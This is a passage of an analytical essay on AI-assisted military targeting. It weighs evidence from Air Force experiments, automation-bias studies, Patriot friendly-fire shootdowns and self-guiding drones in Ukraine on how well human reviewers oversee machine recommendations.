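The US Air Force tried to measure quality as well as speed in its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, six companies and a military team built software for choosing a weapon against a target that someone had already identified. The developers watched crews work without the software, revised it over two weeks, and then compared crews with and without it. In the third experiment, American, Canadian and British operators planned whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and other support it would need.

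| Experiment | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Second: choosing a weapon | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| Third: planning a course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best system |

The official account of the second experiment, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and claims it produced 30 times as many options as people did. The figures in the table, which come from Space Force general Robert Claude, amount to about three times as many. Neither source explains the difference.

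The general told The War Zone that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). For example, it might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. He expected a person would have to check for such mistakes for the foreseeable future.

The software finished nearly 16 minutes sooner than the crews, but an operator who then spent 95 seconds checking each of its ten options would use up all the time saved. At larger volumes, nobody could check everything. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and checking 6,000 solutions for one minute each would take 100 hours.

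The third experiment is better evidence for the software. The best program produced workable options 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for typical human performance, which counts against the assumption that faster planning must be worse. However, the people in the simulation had to add the effects of weather by hand. In the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley calls the results initial and does not say who judged the plans, how many people took part, or why trained operators produced so many unworkable options. The task may have been unfamiliar, or the judges may have been strict.

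Neither experiment tested whether the target was the right one. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the operators' performance and workload in the second experiment, but the official account gives no numbers. Those numbers might show how long operators examined a recommendation before accepting it and how often they caught a bad one. One American lieutenant in the third experiment was sceptical at first, found some of the outputs to be "about 80% solutions" and came to trust the software more. Without such data, nobody can tell whether her increased trust was justified.

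### Who gets the time that software saves

Defenders of these tools argue that people who do less clerical work have more time for judgment. Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in the third experiment, said that AI could free time "to focus on the human aspects of warfare". If Cukor is right that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data, there may be a lot of time to free.

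Suppose staff at the hypothetical headquarters spend 20 of the 28.8 minutes per target on searching and copying, which leaves 8.8 for judgment. New software cuts the searching and copying to 2 minutes.

- With 1,000 targets, reviewers have 26.8 minutes to judge each one, three times as long as before.
- With about 2,670 targets, they are back to 8.8 minutes.
- With 5,000 targets, they have less than 4 minutes, although the software works exactly as promised.

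A rough calculation from Cukor's estimate suggests that if software took over the entire 97 per cent, the same analysts could handle about 33 times as many targets without having less time to analyse each one. The increase in daily targets that the NGA official described to Manson was larger, at least fifty-fold. The two figures describe different kinds of work, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a rise in the number of targets can use up even very large savings in analysts' time.

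Saving time can improve human review if the number of targets grows more slowly than the savings, the people whose time is freed stay on to review, and they have access to evidence that could change their minds. Another twenty minutes with the file on the Minab school would probably have achieved little unless someone had also checked evidence outside it. In the known cases, the 18th Airborne Corps matched earlier performance with far fewer people, while Israel and Central Command struck more targets. None of the accounts describes reviewers spending longer on each target after the software arrived, although armed forces seldom publish such details.

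Commanders can have good reasons to use some of the time saved to act faster. A missile launcher may fire or drive away while a reviewer is still reading, and people can die because of the delay. That reason does not apply to a building that has stood in the same place for years, so a commander could allow more time to review it.

Reviewers rarely choose how much time they have to check a target. Political leaders choose when a war starts, commanders set the number of strikes they want, and budget officials decide how many posts to fund. Together they have largely fixed the review time before a reviewer opens the first file. This is a clear case of the linked decisions Ekelhof describes, because an order about tempo limits the scrutiny of every target, even though it isn't about any particular one. A reviewer with three minutes can still reject a target that he or she has had no time to check.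 But officers in Gaza told The Guardian that their superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets", and rejecting targets for lack of time goes against that demand.

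## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

A reviewer who has three minutes and can reject a target still has to decide how much to trust the program that proposed it. Trusting it is often sensible. If a program identifies radars correctly 97 times in 100 and a reviewer does so 80 times, always accepting the program's answer will lead to fewer mistakes than always accepting the reviewer's. The reviewer improves on the program's results only by telling the three wrong recommendations from the 97 correct ones.

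### Automation bias, distrust and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting a program's "military" label for a relay mast when the target folder also contains a telephone company's current lease for it. If an officer never looks for people in a yard because the program has drawn no boxes around any, that is an error of omission.

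Better software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of research which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, a program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch half of them, so 50 get through. An improved version makes only 10 mistakes, but reviewers have grown used to its being right and catch just one, so 9 get through. The improved version is clearly preferable, but the reviewers now prevent one mistake per 1,000 recommendations instead of 50.

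The opposite failure is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a 2019 paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, describes experiments in which people trusted human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm outperform them. It also describes a survey in which controllers who direct air support for ground troops tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, although other military personnel dispute that this reflects what happens in the field. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of distrust leading to deaths. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

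Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. If a program estimates that a strike will kill three civilians, an analyst who thinks this is too low may raise it to five when the evidence supports twelve. Anchoring can therefore affect even someone who notices that the program is wrong. A human colleague's first estimate can have the same effect.

All of these problems are worse for a person who sees only the machine's summary. Without the picture, they can't check whether the label is right, so they can judge it only by the program's general reputation and will tend to accept nearly everything or doubt nearly everything. If the machine's figure has anchored their own estimate, they can't use the summary to work out a better one.

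### Judging before and after the advice

In some experiments, people give their own answer, then see the machine's advice and can change their minds. These experiments measure how often advice overturns a judgment people have already made. In others, people can consult the machine before they have thought about the problem, so the experiments measure how often people use its answer instead of forming their own judgment.

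Analysts using Maven mostly see the machine's answer first, because its yellow box is already on the image when they open it. Experiments in which people answer before seeing the machine's answer may therefore understate how strongly software influences targeting staff. They could also overstate it, since asking people to answer again may suggest that their first answer was wrong.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

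Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, the person then received an identification from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

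People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in it, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The researchers estimate that people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with somewhat more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits.

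A participant who switched answers may have been correcting a mistake on good advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. A trained imagery analyst would start with far more skill. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who tends to follow a machine than about how often a targeting cell would approve the wrong target.

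In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Out of all these rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates from a statistical model are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

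This is the best evidence that military people may resist bad advice better than the public does, but it doesn't show why. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52 per cent. They also knew more about AI and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but they could not assign people to West Point at random. The stakes were also low, since cadets earned only a tiny amount of course credit. Cadets have not yet served as officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

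Their result on distrust is harder to interpret. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the advice was correct in only about half of the AI rounds, so the cadets' 229 rejections in 516 rounds would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. If so, the experiment doesn't show how much the cadets distrusted the AI.

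It also leaves out errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the adviser had failed to mention.

### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task and found much greater reliance. Participants in a mock drone mission watched eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

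The robot was programmed to contradict the participant in half of the twelve trials, whether or not the participant was right. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. Participants still reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot contradicted them, and only 53.8 per cent of their final answers in those cases were right.

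The second experiment in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* involved 423 people online. They reversed 67.3 per cent of the identifications that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People still reversed 65.1 per cent of the identifications contradicted by a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. When the robot agreed and people kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random. In a chain of approvals, a matching recommendation could therefore make an officer more confident in a mistake without adding any evidence.

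Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not meant to model how the military identifies targets. Participants were students or members of the public, they had no legal adviser or colleague to ask, and nobody told them which answers had been correct. They also had to rely on memory because they could not look at the symbol again. Their position was therefore closer to that of an officer who has only a summary than to that of an analyst with a clear picture. The cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, which may be one reason they followed bad advice much less often, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

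People did take the stakes into account. They were less likely to reverse their first answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, so the robot could more easily talk them out of a strike than into one. They were also less likely to reverse their first answer when it was right.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

Commanders also receive advice on questions with no factual answer, such as how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 American cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. It helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

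The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to distribute deaths between soldiers and civilians on a five-point scale. Saving every civilian meant six million deaths in total, while saving every soldier meant four million. After the cadets recorded their own choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured the soldiers, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. When the same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original choice and 14 with a different one.

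The robot and the human had almost the same influence, at 49 and 48 per cent. People's willingness to be persuaded is therefore not limited to advice from machines, and replacing the robot with a staff officer would not have removed it. No group answered three times without advice, so repeated questioning may have caused some of the changes. The choices involved millions of imaginary deaths and no legal adviser, so the results are weak evidence of how a commander would judge a strike on one building. The cadets had known their adviser for months, which is more realistic than in most laboratory work.

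### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania gave participants seven reasoning problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Some participants had no AI. The others could consult a chatbot before answering. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some problems and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer on others.

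In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People without access solved 45.8 per cent of the problems, while people with access solved 71.0 per cent of those the chatbot got right and 31.5 per cent of those it got wrong. People with access were also about 12 points out of 100 more confident, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

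Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny and stops working out their own. Their figures for following advice cover only people who chose to open the chatbot, and people who trusted AI more opened it more often. A member of a targeting cell may not be able to choose whether to consult the machine.

In a second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one problem, and about half of them had 30 seconds per problem.

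| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct AI answer after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong AI answer after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Problems solved with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| The one problem without AI: share who solved it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Time pressure made people worse at the problems but not noticeably more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, because they followed most of those even with unlimited time. This suggests that longer military reviews are necessary but may achieve little alone. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, a study of similar problems without AI, similarly found that hurrying people clearly harmed their performance, while the evidence that slowing them down helped was equivocal and the benefit small. These experiments are only loosely comparable to military reviews such as the 20-second checks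 that one officer described in Gaza, and Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds there probably incorrect.

The problems also differ from target folders in that they are short puzzles, the participants had no special training in them, and wrong answers harmed nobody. But the wrong answers were plausible, like a military label on a building inside a naval compound. An analyst trained to consider what else a building might be would have an advantage over the participants, unless the software had already labeled the building.

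### When several trained people see the same recommendation

None of these experiments tested a whole targeting staff. Extra reviewers help less when they rely on the same false record, and a persuasive recommendation can also make them less useful.

Suppose each of three reviewers accepts 8 per cent of wrong recommendations, close to the estimate for the cadets. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept about 5 wrong recommendations in 10,000. Now suppose that nine in ten wrong recommendations are so implausible that nobody accepts them, and that each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the rest, which are more plausible. Each reviewer still accepts 8 per cent overall, but all three will accept 512 in 10,000. This can happen even if each reviewer has separate evidence to consult, because a reviewer who finds the recommendation convincing may never look at that evidence.

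A legal adviser can break the pattern by asking a different question, such as what civilian use the site has, but offers little protection by asking only whether a strike on the target as described would be lawful. Real stakes might make people more careful than laboratory volunteers, but real operations also involve fatigue, fear for friendly troops and pressure from superiors, almost none of which the experiments reproduce.

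### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy but one of the less reliable. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. According to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. In the relay example, a program might justify the label "military" by pointing to army vehicles beside the hut and encrypted signals from the mast, but neither observation would reveal whether the mast also carried the town's calls.

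Confidence displays influence people. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. In the experiment, this description had no connection with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were responding to the adviser's reputation. Doing so would be sensible if the description were reliable. In the survey of nine countries, the same description increased how often people changed their answers after AI advice by less than two percentage points.

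A numerical confidence score for each recommendation gives people more information than a general description of the system. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that such scores helped people trust a model when it was likely to be right, but that this was not enough to improve their joint decisions, which also required people to have knowledge that the model lacked.

Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments recorded their own judgment before seeing the robot's, a precaution against anchoring, but still reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first, so the precaution may have helped somewhat. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such precautions more directly by comparing ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by requiring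 them to decide first or to ask for the recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them least, which is a practical problem for an armed force that chooses software partly on user feedback.

Experiments that predate modern AI offer some support for holding people personally accountable. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for matters, because staff who must explain why they produced so few targets, as officers in Gaza described, have a reason to accept recommendations.

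Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback together in a third experiment with 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group, and became slightly more willing to accept correct ones. This is the largest improvement in any of the recent studies, and it came from being better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than from general suspicion. Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Target reviewers also do not get immediate feedback. They may learn that a building was a school only weeks after a strike, if ever. Exercises can supply this feedback, because the instructors know which targets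 are wrong.

Training has the most optimistic advocates but little direct evidence behind it. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI followed its recommendations more readily than people with almost none, which is a reason for caution about short courses. But the survey compared different people rather than tracking anyone through a course, so it can't show that a brief introduction would make an officer more credulous.

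People may also learn a flawed program's mistakes by working with it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which participants classified images with help from a biased AI and then continued without it. They kept making the AI's errors and extended the same bias to ambiguous images. A targeting staff that switched off its software for a second look might therefore not get an independent opinion. Analysts who had spent a year learning from the program what a military mast looks like might make the same mistake on their own.

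## What is left to the operator when the weapon acts by itself

An autonomous weapon attacks unless someone stops it, whereas a recommended strike goes ahead only if a reviewer approves it. The American Patriot battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, can work either way. In semi-automatic mode it tracks and classifies objects, and the crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the crew halts the engagement.

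In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls the crew's role in automatic mode "supervisory control". He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, and he led the Army's study of Patriot crews after they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### What supervision demands

A supervisor must keep watching through long periods when nothing goes wrong, know what the system is about to do, and step in within seconds if the action would be a mistake. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this. Michael Vane, the general who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

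Boredom during quiet periods helps cause an operator's panic when an alarm sounds. Someone who directs every step of an engagement already knows which aircraft are nearby and what they have been doing. A supervisor who hasn't been following closely has to work this out after the alarm, and so notices the problem later and takes longer to act. Long trouble-free periods also lead supervisors to skip checks. Over months and years, they lose the ability to do the job by hand, a known problem among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls.

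Patriot crews in Iraq had few chances to learn when to doubt the system. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days over about 60 Patriot batteries, while only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. If each alarm had appeared at only one battery, the crews of at least 47 of the 60 batteries would have seen none all month.

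Hawley argues that automation does not reduce the need for expertise, contrary to common belief. To know when a program is wrong, operators have to understand how it classifies objects and where it tends to fail. But after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow all air traffic "have atrophied". The Army chose what to train, so automation alone doesn't explain that loss.

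### The Tornado

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step. The Army used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and came to trust it.

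On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes how several failures combined:

1. **Classification.** The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile and other signs. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.
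2. **Identification.** The battery sent an electronic challenge and received no answer. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure, of which its crew had no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
3. **Display.** The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
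4. **Communication.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
5. **Decision.** The crew had about one minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

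According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons, so the crew were much like an analyst who sees only a program's label. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile.

In an earlier Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) put the time available at less than ten seconds, but he was discussing ballistic missiles, and the crew thought they faced an anti-radiation missile. The British investigators' figure of one minute is more credible because they had witness statements and the aircraft's flight data. A minute might have been long enough to ask the neighbouring battery about the track, but the crew would have needed some reason to doubt the symbol.

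DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. It also describes the crew as launching the missile, so the shootdown is a case of people accepting a machine's classification rather than of a weapon firing by itself.

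### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In Hawley's account, radar interference on 2 April made the system register a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion command post, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest interceptor searches for its target with its own radar as it approaches. With no missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

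The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Under the safeguard, a human still decided whether to fire, but did so by giving a command that sounded like preparation. A person with authority over a weapon can therefore fire it without realising.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

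According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. This is compatible with Hawley's account, because they could all have believed it was a missile before anyone meant to fire. If they were all relying on the same false track, they agreed because they shared the same error.

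### What the military changed

The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every launch. In Hawley's view, this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile may land before approval arrives. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to approve launches in 2017.

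The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British wanted aircrews to test their identification systems after take-off and to receive a cockpit warning of every kind of failure. The US Army increased oversight of launch decisions and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications.

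The Army tested new software and a larger command post because it had recognised that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone. According to Hawley, crews in the test still shot down friendly aircraft far too often under conditions like those of 2003. Army evaluators found that the new software demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, training courses were not substantially longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its rules on human control.

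Friendly fire by air defences has continued. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that a US Navy escort ship shot down another F/A-18 during a deployment against the Houthis in Yemen. That loss alone is not evidence that automation was to blame.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems and four sets of failures

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Patriot is part of a wider pattern. They support a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and the University of Southern Denmark published their study with Drone Wars UK, a campaigning organisation. They catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven provide short-range defence, eleven protect larger areas, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

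The catalogue draws on manufacturers' marketing, government statements, and think-tank and press reports. Bode and Watts recorded each system's reaction time and the number of targets it can handle at once as rough indicators of how much room is left for a person. Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Russia's S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

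Nobody can deliberate about each target at that speed. But the figures show only what the systems can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they rarely know what rules crews follow when using the systems. A crew may seldom switch on the automatic mode. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate, and countries use the word "autonomous" differently.

Bode and Watts then examine how people and machines interacted in four sets of shoot-downs.

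| Shoot-down | Deaths | Problems for the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, by the US cruiser *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Four minutes, a simultaneous sea battle and a confusing display |
| Two coalition aircraft, by Patriot, 2003 | 3 | False classifications and training that encouraged trust |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, by a Buk launcher in Ukraine, 2014 | 298 | Probably no link to the radar and command vehicles or to civilian air traffic data |
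| Ukraine International Airlines 752, by a Tor-M1 in Iran, 2020 | 176 | About ten seconds, warnings of cruise missiles and no contact with superiors |

On the *Vincennes*, the Aegis combat system automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number passed to a Navy aircraft landing elsewhere. The captain didn't know. His crew also told him that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when the display showed it climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data but held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types, so Kahn and colleagues oversimplify the case when they describe it as distrust of a correct identification.

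These cases are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than they appear. The *Vincennes*'s captain decided to fire, and Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner would not have fitted its computer's profile of a cruise missile. Nobody has established which mode the Buk was in. Because Bode and Watts chose cases in which something went wrong, their study cannot show how often crews prevent mistakes. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a person with ten seconds and a symbol on a screen has little control over the attack, whether the task is to fire the weapon or to stop it from firing.

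Bode and Watts also made an early version of Bode's argument that routine practice has made reduced human control seem acceptable. Their best evidence for this unspoken norm is a 2020 statement from an unlikely source, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". Watts later urged Britain, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used.

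There is also evidence against the claim, because neither the US Navy nor the Air Force simply accepted a smaller human role. After the *Vincennes* disaster, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis display. After the Patriot shoot-downs, the Air Force removed the batteries' authority to decide when to fire. Bode and Watts reply that such changes never led anyone to reconsider whether more automation was appropriate, and Hawley's account of the later tests supports them. But an unspoken norm is hard to test, because Bode and Watts can count both silence and limited reform as acceptance.

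They also argue that control at the moment of use matters more than control during development. The Tornado case suggests that the two are hard to separate. Other people had already determined most of what the crew could do in that minute when they chose the classification criteria, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Ekelhof's premise about linked decisions therefore applies to defensive systems too.

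### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine leave the choice of target to a person more clearly than a Patriot in automatic mode does. A pilot flies the drone towards its target by live video, but jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. Some drones therefore carry a small computer that can complete the approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle.

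The attack becomes irreversible when the pilot can no longer call the drone off. If the link holds, that may be just before impact. If jamming cuts the link just after the pilot marks the vehicle, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour still needs 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. In that time a child could reach the vehicle, or the software could switch to a civilian car beside it, and the pilot might not see it happen. The F-16 pilot bombing through cloud had a similar problem, but the drone pilot has at least seen the target shortly before the strike.

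Militaries have a strong reason to adopt self-guidance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that it raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Those figures do not show how many of the targets were lawful. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail an optical fibre, which lets the pilot keep control until impact, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

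It is less clear how often either army lets software choose the target. Bode notes that people usually approve attacks by loitering munitions, but that some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval. Developers commonly say that a person always gives the strike command, and they have an interest in saying so because many investors and foreign governments are wary of autonomous weapons. But a company may also overstate its weapon's autonomy to make it sound more advanced. In 2023 the Ukrainian drone maker Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out some attacks without human oversight.

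Such claims are weak evidence of what units do at the front, and there appears to be no reliable public count of attacks by how much the operator delegated to the software. It helps to ask developers what the software does when it loses the marked vehicle. If it breaks off the attack, the weapon can hit only targets the pilot chose, but if it looks for another vehicle of the same type, the software may choose the next target.

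### From missile defence to attacks among civilians

The case for letting a weapon act by itself is strongest in defence, where the people a crew is protecting may die if it hesitates over a real missile. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop can make some systems less effective, such as ship defences that must react faster than a person can. Hawley also supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who tried to manage each interception. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused casualties or damage among coalition forces.

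This justification doesn't apply to most attacks on the ground. A drone that finds a parked truck can usually turn back, or wait while someone examines the picture. Ground targets are also harder to define. Patriot's software confused aircraft with missiles even though few civilian objects move like a ballistic missile, whereas a truck full of ammunition may look exactly like one full of vegetables. Phalanx protects the ship that carries it, while a searching drone may fly over streets that its commander has not seen for hours.

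The Patriot crews' difficulties are more relevant to offensive weapons than the reasons for automating Patriot are. Broad target criteria will produce false alarms among civilians too, and an operator who doesn't know what mode a drone is in may start an attack by accident. Loss of attention and skill is a much greater danger for someone who supervises dozens of drones that find their own targets, and who rarely has a reason to intervene, than for a pilot who picks a target on every flight. That pilot may still lose practice at steering the final approach.

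## Whether AI-assisted targeting has reduced civilian harm

Supporters of automated missile defence can cite results such as the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003. The comparable result for AI in offensive targeting would be fewer civilian deaths. If Ekelhof is right that software can leave people better informed and more in control, and if such people strike more accurately, the benefit should eventually appear in casualty figures.

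Better information and more accurate strikes do not necessarily reduce civilian harm. A commander with excellent information about a site may still approve a strike expected to kill ten civilians there. An accurate strike can also hit the wrong place if the intended target is wrong, as happened at Minab.

### How software could protect civilians

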